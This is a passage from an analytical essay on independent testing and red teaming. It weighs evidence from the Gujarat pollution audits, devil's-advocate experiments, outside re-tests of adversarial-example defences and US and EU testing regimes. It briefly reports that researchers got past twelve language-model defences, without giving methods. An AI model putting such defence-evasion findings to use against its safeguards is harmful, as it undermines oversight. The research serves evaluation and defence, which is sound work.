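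Reputation is a weaker check on testers than on sellers of ordinary goods, because the person who pays for a test is usually not the person a false clean report would mislead. A restaurant that serves bad food loses the customers who ate it, but a lenient testing firm misleads the developers' customers, and some developers may prefer it for that reason. Reputation makes testers careful only if someone who wants the truth has a say in who gets the work. That could be an insurer, a regulator or a large buyer that refuses reports from firms it doesn't trust.

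Readers also need a way to recognise bad testing, but a serious flaw that comes to light after a clean report is only weak evidence that the testers suppressed it. They may have honestly missed it or had no permission to look there. In the table, the honest outside tester gives a clean report on 40% of flawed products, and the in-house tester with a disclosure rate of 0.4 does so on 64%. One clean report on a flawed product therefore multiplies the odds that the tester is the second kind by only 1.6. It would take five such reports in a row to multiply those odds by more than ten.

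Concern for their reputation therefore restrains paid testers more when any competent tester would have found the flaw, or when an employee might reveal what the firm left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends supplementing reputation with public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the companies under audit, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. Economic models show only the direction in which payment shifts what testers report, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

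Outsiders who take no money from a developer may also have something to lose. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. A university researcher whose future papers depend on a developer's goodwill is in much the same position as the consultant who hopes to have a contract renewed.

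### Bad news and false alarms

Interests can also push a tester toward reporting serious flaws. An outsider may want a striking paper, a headline, a new law, customers for its own security product or, like Schell with Multics, support for a redesign. Beliefs can matter as much as money, and a financial disclosure won't reveal an evaluator's conviction that a technology is dangerous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, but finds political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain.

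A developer can easily catch a tester who invents a break-in by trying the attack, but exaggeration is harder to catch. When an AI model gives dangerous instructions, for example, people can repeat the request and get similar text, yet disagree about whether the instructions would work or add anything to what a textbook says. So it is reasonable to assume that testers never raise false alarms about whether a flaw exists, but less reasonable to assume that they never exaggerate how serious it is.

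Suppose again that 50 of 100 products have a serious flaw. An eager outside tester reports serious flaws in 40 of those 50, and also in ten sound products that have only minor problems, so 80% of the outsider's reports are correct. An in-house tester whose employer discourages bad news reports serious flaws in only 18 of the flawed products and in one sound product, so about 95% of that tester's reports are correct.

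A tester who depends on the developer is more credible when reporting flaws than when reporting good results. Someone who risks a contract or a promotion by reporting a flaw probably has strong evidence for it. But a safety team that wants a bigger budget, or a company that wants its product to sound frighteningly powerful, may gain from reporting flaws. A developer may also publish a few flaws it has already repaired to make the rest of a report look candid, so readers can believe those flaws are real without assuming the list is complete.

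The eager outsider's clean reports deserve more trust than its alarms might suggest. Of the 50 products it passes, ten (20%) have a serious flaw, compared with 29% of those passed by the calmer outsider, who finds fewer flaws. The eager outsider searches harder because it is eager, and it did not want to report finding nothing.

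## Experiments on paid, appointed and outside critics

Nobody seems to have run the ideal experiment, which would randomly assign red teams to work for the developer or for somebody else. The nearest evidence comes from factories that hire people to measure their pollution, groups that appoint a member to disagree, and researchers who attack one another's computer defences.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

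In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and takes samples of waste water and chimney gases. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement for about half of the factories in the study.

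The old rules already included some common remedies for divided loyalty. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. The regulator still thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement. Under the old system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

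The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most of them made textiles. A random draw left 240 under the old rules as a control group and put 233 in a treatment group, for which the researchers changed four things:

1. They picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
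3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of control factories, where the auditors did not expect a check. Auditors hired by the factories had reported 7% of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges'.

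Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. In the treatment group the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 5%. If auditors never reported a factory as over the limit when it was within it, about a third of the control group's readings reported as within the limit were really over it, compared with about one in twelve in the treatment group.

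Factories knew the audit dates in advance, so some of the gap in the control group could come from managers who ran their filters only on that day. That would not explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. Treated factories had at least as much reason to prepare for a visit, so this behaviour probably did not cause the difference between the groups.

The treated factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control factories, and capping the highest 1% of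 readings lowers it to 0.11.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Comparing each firm's reports across the two groups, the researchers found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a treated factory than at a control factory. The same firms reported differently when somebody else chose and paid them, so the result does not depend on more honest firms having joined the experiment. This supports the view that customers should look at a tester's contract before asking about the tester's character.

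### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every treated factory received all of them. The sample was too small to test each change alone, and they doubted that some would work alone. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could go on inventing readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks.

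Auditors reported higher pollution at treated factories from the first season, a year before accuracy affected their pay, so the other changes probably had some effect. Their readings then drifted down, but rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The checks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at control factories, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check there as well. None of this evidence comes from random assignment, so something else could have changed at the same time.

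Only random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent of the factory. The checks and the bonus made them more dependent on somebody else, who wanted accurate readings and could detect wrong ones. The higher fee also helped auditors afford to do the work, but the researchers estimated that it did not quite cover the extra cost for a firm that had previously skipped the sampling, so it was hardly a reward for honesty. The fall from 29% to 5% therefore should not be credited entirely to independence. Some people now propose central payment for AI testers, and the Gujarat results support this best when somebody also checks the testers' work.

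It's harder to check a red team this way. A second engineer can repeat an emissions reading a week later with the same instruments and get close to the right answer, whereas a flaw missing from a red team's report is only weak evidence of dishonesty. A commissioner could hide a few flaws in the product and count how many the testers report, much as Karger and Schell hid a trap door in Multics to see whether Honeywell would notice. But this would measure only how well the testers find the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant.

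The auditors also knew what to look for and where the chimney was. Their reports were wrong because they skipped measurements or changed the numbers, so the experiment is good evidence that payment can affect effort and the disclosure rate. It gives little information about the imagination a tester needs to find an unknown flaw. The result should apply best to routine work, such as confirming that a developer has closed a list of known holes.

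The 29% figure is a poor guide to how often paid red teams hide what they find, even if the direction of the effect is the same. This is because an accurate high reading only exposed a factory owner to the risk of a penalty, whereas a developer usually wants to know about flaws, though it may prefer that outsiders don't.

### Critics who object because somebody asked them to

When an employee is told to attack a company's plan, colleagues may take the criticism less seriously because they know it was assigned, even if the employee has no reason to hide anything. Psychologists and management researchers have examined this problem by studying devil's advocates.

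In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Much of this research compared devil's advocacy with an "expert" approach, in which decision makers receive advice that nobody is assigned to object to. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups also did better than with the expert approach when they used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic attacks the first plan and proposes a rival.

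Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from half a century of research on structured conflict. Laboratory experiments tended to favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, and the experiments generally left out leadership. This is a serious gap for understanding red teams, whose members may have to criticise a plan written by the person who decides on their promotions.

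In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) ran an experiment with middle managers who were rising quickly in their companies. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that aimed for consensus, but their members were less willing to accept those decisions, which could matter to a company that has to carry them out.

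An appointed critic therefore seems better than no critic. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know whether an appointed critic is as good as somebody who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account of the research in Spirituality & Health, describes the design of her first experiment on this, begun in 1998. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person. The options ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

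The messages participants saw were prepared in advance. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high payment as a personal opinion. In others, that member made exactly the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

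Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested three versions of the devil's advocate. The group did not know the critic's real view in the first version, knew that she privately agreed with the majority in the second, and knew that she believed her own argument in the third. In each version, an accomplice typed the same scripted comments during eight rounds of discussion of a management problem, and participants then suggested solutions.

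Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three devil's advocates. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed her own arguments. This is odd, because the critic in the last version held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter, as the others knew, and used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Spirituality & Health suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role, because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

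These experiments measured how listeners thought and how many ideas they had. There was no correct payment for the injured person, so nobody could check whether sincere dissent led to a more accurate verdict. The scripts also removed any differences in what the critics might have noticed. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people can struggle to argue for points they don't believe, so a real devil's advocate may do worse than a scripted one. But an organisation can give an appointed red team weeks to search for problems, while a sincere doubter may have only one meeting.

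The 2001 experiment seems to have no published direct replication, although related studies mostly agree with it. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, in others they disagreed, and some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they preferred. It seems to have done this partly by making them less confident.

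*Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* likewise sums up the research as favouring natural dissent. Natural and appointed dissent may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups repeatedly decide how to divide money between two alternatives. People in this position often keep backing a losing choice. This tendency was weaker when group members disagreed beforehand and the group also appointed a devil's advocate.

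A newer experiment used a language model as the critic. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates by online chat. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. The model joined two-thirds of the groups and raised objections when members agreed too quickly. It did not know which candidate was best, so it dissented only because it had been assigned to.

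Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly. With it, 26 of 46 (57%) did, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. The model also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak, so the objections may explain only part of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so it may have helped partly by getting people to agree.

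Nemeth's results are most worrying when an employee is told to argue against a plan, because colleagues may listen to her objections and become more confident that they were right. If she breaks into a server, they can't dismiss the break-in as role play, though they can still argue that a real attacker would never bother. An employee who already doubts the plan may be more useful than one chosen because it is her turn, but the 2001 experiment suggests that even the doubter is less effective once a manager formally appoints her.

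Being sincere is different from being an outsider. An engineer who has complained about a product for a year is a sincere dissenter on the company's payroll, while a consultant hired to raise objections is closer to a devil's advocate. Sincere critics can also be wrong, as Team B was about Soviet bombers. Nemeth argues that dissent improves other people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. That may help a committee that is still choosing between plans, but a developer who wants a list of real flaws needs the critic to be right.

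### Defences tested by their makers and then by others

In machine learning, outsiders have often attacked a system soon after its makers published their own test of it. Many of these systems were defences against "adversarial examples", such as pictures altered to fool an image-recognition program. By 2013, researchers had discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a program mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Others then designed programs to resist these changes, and usually reported how many altered pictures their program still recognised.

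In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine of these defences, all from papers accepted for that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The designers claimed that the defences would resist an attacker who knew everything about the system, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on an effect that made standard attacks fail without making the program much safer. The team defeated six of these completely and one partly, and did not overturn the claims for the other two defences.

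Two years later Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and got past all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). By then, researchers expected anyone who proposed a defence to test it with attacks designed for it, and the designers of these thirteen had tried to do so. Tramèr's team chose defences that would be useful for teaching, so the result does not show how often defences in general failed. Athalye's nine are better evidence of that because they were a whole category from one conference, and Athalye's team reported its failures as well as its successes.

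The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported getting past twelve recent defences, most of which had seemed almost unbreakable in their designers' own tests.

There is little sign that designers concealed flaws they found in their own defences. Many released their code, which someone hiding a known flaw would be unlikely to do, and the designers in the 2020 study had made a real attempt at the right kind of test. But they had a motive to stop early, since a researcher who breaks her own defence the night before a deadline has no paper to submit, and this may have affected how long they kept looking.

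Differences in skill probably explain more. Carlini helped write all three re-testing papers, and few people had as much practice at breaking defences, while most designers had spent their time learning to build them. Carlini might well have found the same flaws if a designer had paid him to look before publication. Aleksander Madry, one of Tramèr's co-authors, had both built and broken defences, and his group had built one of the two whose claims survived in 2018.

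Time is a less convincing explanation. A designer has to divide a few months between building the defence, testing it and writing the paper, while an attacker can spend every day on the attack. But Athalye's team examined nine defences and published its results before the conference opened, so it can't have spent very long on each.

Outsiders who attack a design after its designer has would have an advantage even if both sides were equally honest, skilled and patient. By the time the designer publishes, she has repaired every flaw her own attacks could find, so only the flaws she missed are left for the outsiders.

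Suppose a defence starts with 20 flaws, and two equally good teams would each find half of them, independently. The designers find ten and repair them. When they test the finished defence in the same way, they find nothing, because the ten remaining flaws are the ones they miss. The outsiders then find about five of those ten. A reader who compares only the published results will think the outsiders are far better testers. If the outsiders had gone first and the designers had attacked the repaired version, the designers would have looked better.

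Because of this second-mover advantage, a long series of broken defences does not show that outsiders are more honest or more able. A developer could easily get much of the same advantage by keeping some of its own testers away from the product until their colleagues can find nothing more, and then letting them attack the finished version. These testers might still miss some of what a stranger would find, because they would share the company's habits.

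The outsiders' own interests may also have affected the overall record, since teams that attack one defence and fail often have nothing to publish.

Skill and the order of testing probably account for most of the difference between the designers' and the outsiders' results, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. The re-tests are strong evidence that a designer's last clean test is a poor guide to what a capable newcomer would find, but much weaker evidence on whether it matters who employs the newcomer.

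### What each design can isolate

| Evidence | Difference of interest | What else differed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Who chose and paid the auditor | Checks, a bonus for accuracy and a higher fee | Accuracy of reports on known pollutants |
| Nemeth's experiments | Whether somebody had asked the critic to object | Nothing in the critic's script | Listeners' thoughts and solutions |
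| Re-tested defences | Whether the testers had designed the defence | Skill, time, motive and the order of testing | Whether an attack worked |

The Gujarat experiment is the only one of the three in which researchers changed who paid the critics, and they did so at random. They also began checking the auditors' work, which is the experiment's main weakness as evidence about independence. Nemeth's experiments isolate a single difference, whether the critic is sincere or appointed, but a critic can be either under any employer, and nobody's salary depended on the discussion. The re-tests come closest to real red teaming because people were searching for unknown flaws in complicated systems. But nobody assigned the attackers at random, and they differed from the designers in almost every way that might matter.

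Researchers could run a better experiment without a very large budget. They could hide the same flaws in many copies of a product and recruit testers of similar skill. All the testers would get the same fee and number of days, but a random half would be told that the developer would decide whom to hire for the next job. The testers' computers would record every successful attack, so the researchers could compare what each tester found with what each tester reported. This would separate the effect of the prospect of more paid work on how many flaws testers find from its effect on what share of those flaws they report. An experiment lasting a few weeks could not reproduce the loyalty and shared assumptions that an employee acquires over ten years at a company.

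## Testers employed by the organisation under test, outside AI

Government agencies and their contractors have employed testers for decades, and some of the files are now public. Inspectors usually opened these files because somebody had complained, so the files probably show more problems than those of an average programme would. But they record who gave the testers orders, who read their reports and what happened afterwards.

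### Guards who attacked nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants in the United States and has tested their guards with mock attacks since 1982. The attackers try to reach and damage the equipment that protects the reactor or the spent fuel, and the guards try to stop them. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the NRC chose the targets in the 1990s but the industry supplied the attackers. Some were guards at the plant they attacked, and others came from other plants or the police.

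The NRC suspended the exercises after the September 2001 terrorist attacks and decided that plants should prepare for a stronger enemy. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC needed to oversee plant security more strictly. In trial exercises at 14 plants, NRC staff saw mock attackers who lacked the skills of a well-trained enemy. The NRC thought these attackers had done their best, but they were guards, whose job is to defend plants.

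In 2003 the staff gave the commissioners five options, from changing nothing to creating a federal team. They recommended that the industry train a single pool of attackers to NRC standards. An NRC team would have required 40 new employees, and the staff did not think they could hire and train them by the October 2004 deadline. They also hoped that guards would serve as attackers for two or three years and then return to teach at their own plants. Industry representatives had preferred to change nothing, worrying that a permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers that plants had to be able to stop.

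The Department of Energy, which runs mock attacks at its own nuclear weapons sites, had offered in writing to supply the attackers, but the staff's paper did not mention the offer. The chairman and two commissioners who voted for the industry's pool did not recall hearing of it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the offer workable and thought the paper should have included it.

In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose Wackenhut, a security company, from two bidders and gave it a three-year contract to run the attacking team. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, counted 30 of the 64 and called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest". Representative Christopher Shays spoke of "legitimate concerns about the integrity" of the exercises,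 according to *Wackenhut's Nuclear Security Contract Questioned by Members of Congress, GAO*, a union press release on SecurityInfoWatch. The NRC official in charge of the exercises said that the choice had surprised him.

In its reply to POGO, the NRC (2004) argued that Wackenhut only supplied the attackers. The NRC designed and ran the exercises and judged the results, and its staff and contractors watched the attackers throughout. The industry had also promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of its guards, that Wackenhut would recruit attackers from all plants, including those its competitors guarded, and that no attacker would take part in an exercise at their home plant.

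In March 2006 GAO reported that the NRC had improved the exercises, partly by holding them more often. GAO staff had watched three of them. In one, somebody failed to protect information about the planned attack, which may have helped the plant's guards perform better.

Two months later the NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the industry and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps, but that nobody could guarantee that Wackenhut's attackers and guards were completely separate. The three promises were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. The trade association could check the team's roster, but it had to take the chief executive's word that the attackers' manager reported only to him. In March 2006 that manager moved to another job inside Wackenhut, taking with him what he knew about the exercises.

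The inspectors also found that the NRC was careless with its timetable. It had given contractors the schedule for the next three years, which they did not need. A plant operator's employee on loan to the trade association may have passed on the date of an exercise at one of the operator's plants. Plants learn the date ten weeks ahead, so this probably mattered less than seeing the plan of attack early would have.

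Neither investigation found that Wackenhut's attackers had gone easy on its guards. The inspectors watched exercises at three plants and saw nothing suspicious. One commissioner also told them, with some justification, that the conflict of interest had been worse under the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers. The main safeguard in 2006 was the NRC's presence. NRC inspectors approved each plan of attack, a contractor followed the attackers around the site, and the NRC decided who had won. An observer can spot an attacker who dawdles more easily than one who leaves his best idea out of the plan. These arrangements may have changed since 2006.

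### The FAA's red team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security at the time, set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight members travelled to airports under cover and tried to get fake bombs past security. The testers were FAA employees and sent a written report on each trip to the agency's security headquarters.

Airlines and the firms they hired did the screening, so the red team did not work for the companies it tested. But its results also reflected on the FAA, whose field offices inspected the same checkpoints. In 1997 and 1998, FAA headquarters used the red team to check whether the field offices' results were valid.

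The field inspectors' tests were very different from the red team's. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) explains that inspectors had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag and turn it so that the X-ray operator could easily see it. The FAA had agreed to such rules out of fairness to the airlines. The red team hid its fake bombs among other items, as a terrorist would.

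Screeners failed the red team's tests at high rates for as long as the team existed. In 1996 the team planned 60 tests at Frankfurt of how well screeners X-rayed checked baggage. Screeners missed the first 13 bombs, and the FAA paused the tests so that the American airlines could improve. A few months later the screeners missed another 18 in a row, and the FAA ended the exercise.

The testers had been candid, but headquarters made poor use of their findings. It sent summaries to the field offices, which were responsible for checking that airlines fixed the problems. It also wrote letters of correction to airlines, but usually didn't share the letters or the replies with the field offices. Nobody at headquarters tracked whether airlines had fixed anything. The tests' realism also caused a legal problem. A fine would be upheld only if the test had followed standard criteria known to the screening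 firms, so the FAA considered the red team's results unsuitable for enforcement. It did impose some fines, but screening did not improve for long.

Bogdan Dzakovic, who had joined the team in 1995, believed this was deliberate. After the September 2001 attacks he complained to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government employees. He alleged that FAA managers had suppressed findings to protect the airlines, told the team not to return to airports that did badly, and warned local FAA offices before some tests. He also said a manager had made him leave inconvenient data out of a study of training software.

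The Special Counsel referred the complaint to the transportation secretary, who passed it to the department's inspector general. The FAA belonged to the same department, so this was partly an internal investigation too. In a letter to the president, the Office of Special Counsel (2003) concluded that the inspector general's report supported the core of the complaint, and that the FAA had "grossly mismanaged" the red team, creating a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The inspector general used the milder phrase "programmatic weaknesses".

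The investigators did not find a deliberate cover-up. They accepted that follow-up tests were generally not the team's job, and noted that the team had returned to San Juan, one of the airports in the complaint, in each of the three years after a troubled visit in 1998. They could not confirm the claim about the training software because witnesses disagreed, but they found weaknesses in the study.

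In August 1999 the team's manager, Leo Boivin, did order advance warnings, telling testers to contact the local FAA security manager before testing a type of explosives detector. He said they had often arrived to find the machine broken or without a trained operator. The order broke the team's own rule that tests should be unannounced, but the failure rate rose slightly afterwards. Dzakovic replied that the fake bombs had also become harder to recognise and that most testers had ignored the order. If he was right, the failure rate is weak evidence of whether warnings helped the screeners, and no evidence of why Boivin gave the order.

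Managers had acted on some findings without telling the team. After the Frankfurt tests, the FAA's regional manager trained screeners with X-ray pictures of the test bags, and headquarters used the results to argue for better detection machines. Dzakovic and his colleagues heard nothing and assumed nobody had acted. A team that isn't told what managers have done can easily mistake neglect for suppression, but the Office of Special Counsel pointed out that the effect on security was the same.

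After September 2001, the inspector general's staff temporarily took over the covert tests and found that many of the weaknesses the red team had reported remained. In *The Paul Revere Forum*, Dzakovic argues that the FAA's failures made an attack like the September 11 hijackings inevitable. This claim goes further than the evidence, since a screener's failure to find a hidden bomb doesn't show that better screening would have stopped those hijackers.

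The government disbanded the red team and gave screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration. The agency set up its own covert testing team, a system for tracking recommendations and a database for comparing an airport's results over time. It also barred every former member of the red team from the new team, and told the Special Counsel that this removed any concern about further mismanagement. The Office of Special Counsel found this answer unreasonable, because the investigation had blamed managers and not testers. Dzakovic got a job he described as make-work and filed a complaint of retaliation, which was still open in March 2003.

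### The Pentagon's test office

The US armed services run most of the trials of their own weapons. In 1983, after trouble with the M16 rifle in Vietnam and with the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check these trials from inside the Pentagon. The director's staff review the services' test plans, watch the trials and evaluate whether a weapon works under realistic combat conditions.

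The law gives the director much stronger protection than the FAA's red team had. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director and staff are independent of the Pentagon officials responsible for buying weapons. They can see any record they consider necessary and send observers to any operational test.

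The director can take a concern to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval. Congress removed a similar right in 1993 and restored most of it the following year. Each January the director sends a report to the secretary and to Congress at the same time, with an unclassified version if the original is secret. The services can comment on the draft, but the director can publish without their comments if they are late.

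The president's budget must list the office's money separately. The U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* bars a major weapon from full production until it has completed its operational tests, and those tests cannot begin until the director has approved the plans.

These rules protect the director mainly from the services and the officials who buy weapons, and less from the defense secretary, whose department includes the office. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 members of the armed forces and to stop using contractors. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant functions not required by law. According to the order, the changes would save more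 than $300 million a year.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote in a letter that the cut in the office's budget was almost 80% (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Former officials who spoke to Defense One were less alarmed. They thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025).

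GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the staff cuts were only one of several reasons for this drop. The programmes the office dropped include a new long-range assault aircraft, which the Office of Senator Warren describes as among the Army's highest priorities.

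The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order had stopped the work of the contractor that managed it. These officials have an interest in a larger office, and a higher risk does not show that faulty weapons reached troops. But a third of the staff probably could not have examined even the shorter list of programmes as closely as before.

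The office also lost its senior civilian deputies. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, GAO found that their rank had put the office on a more equal footing with the officers who ran weapons programmes. The deputies had also kept the office running when directors or administrations changed.

Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to fund contracts with outside research centres. The same act required the director to ensure that testing supports the objectives of the system for buying weapons. This may only mean avoiding needless delay, but the duty is awkward for an office that sometimes has to report that a weapon doesn't work. In August 2026 Warren and Norcross wrote that the Pentagon was still not meeting the new funding requirements.

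By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its annual reports from its public website, as *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reports. Congress could still read the findings, but everyone else had to rely on copies put online by POGO, a watchdog. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to see the reports. The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, but its section on the office does not mention a website.

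### Bank testers under European law

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since January 2025. It tries to settle in advance many of the questions that caused trouble at the nuclear plants. The financial firms that authorities select must undergo a full red team test, normally at least every three years, though the ECB (2025) notes that it can change the interval for the banks it supervises. A firm that wants its own employees to do the attacking must meet these conditions in Articles 26 and 27:

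- The supervising authority must approve the use of internal testers.
- The authority must check that the firm has given them enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest while designing and carrying out the test.
- The threat intelligence must come from outside.
- The firm must hire external testers for every third test.

Banks that EU law classes as "significant", broadly the largest, must use external testers for every test. ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT* also requires testers to have technical expertise, to be certified or follow a code of ethics, and to provide assurance that they will protect confidential information.

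The act allows internal testers for a practical reason. Recital 61, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, refers to taking "advantage of internal resources available at corporate level". A firm that already employs skilled attackers can use people who know its systems and avoid paying for a second team. The largest banks are probably banned from using internal testers because their failure would do the most damage and they can best afford outsiders. As a result, the banks most likely to have a strong red team of their own cannot use it for these tests.

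Under this rotation, with one test every three years, a firm that hires outsiders in 2026 could use its own staff in 2029 and 2032 and would not need outsiders again until 2035. A blind spot its employees share could last most of a decade. External threat intelligence should help, because the internal testers then don't choose which attacker to imitate, though they still decide how to imitate it.

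After the test, the European Union (2022) requires the firm to send the authority its repair plans and the summary of findings. The firm can receive its attestation before it has repaired anything, but its supervisor knows what it has promised to do. These rules are too new for a record like the FAA's to exist. Because the findings are confidential, outsiders may never be able to compare internal testers with external ones.

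### Which protections recur

All four organisations let insiders or contractors do at least part of the testing, but they differed in how they separated those testers from the people with an interest in the result.

| Protection | Nuclear plants in 2006 | FAA red team | Pentagon test office | European banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader of the findings | The NRC, which watched the attacks itself | Mainly other FAA offices, which got summaries | Congress | The supervising authority, which gets a summary and a repair plan |
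| Protected budget | Weak: the industry could end the contract at ten days' notice | None in its charter | A separate budget line, and since December 2025 a duty to request enough money | The authority checks internal testers' resources |
| Rotation | Attackers from several companies, none at their home plant | None required | None required | External testers for every third test |
| Outside approval | The NRC approved each plan of attack | None for tests in the United States | The director approves the services' test plans | The authority approves internal testers and the scope |

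The most common safeguards are a second reader and approval from outside the testers' own organisation. They make it harder for a commissioner to change the rules halfway through or to keep an unwelcome result private, two of the problems that ruined Millennium Challenge as a test. The NRC probably had the best version of both, because its inspectors watched each attack themselves rather than relying on someone else's summary.

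Protected budgets are rarer and seem to be the easiest to get around. In May 2025 the Pentagon's test office had its own budget line and a legal right to sufficient staff, and neither prevented the cuts. A separate line lets Congress see that an office has lost its money, but Congress still has to act. Rotating testers costs less and helps with a different problem, which is that testers come to share their colleagues' assumptions, but it doesn't help if the new testers report to the same indifferent manager.

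None of these protections addresses the failure at the FAA, where the red team reported weaknesses year after year to the responsible officials, who did too little about them. Outside testers would have sent their reports to the same headquarters. The Pentagon's rules leave a similar gap, because the law requires a weapon to complete its operational tests before full production but not to do well in them.

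A second reader helps with this only if they can compel repairs, as a regulator often can, or embarrass the people who refuse to make them. Somebody also has to check that the repairs worked, preferably by repeating the attack that succeeded. The FAA left follow-up to its field offices, whose tests were much easier, so a checkpoint could pass without fixing anything the red team had found.

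## Red teams employed by AI developers

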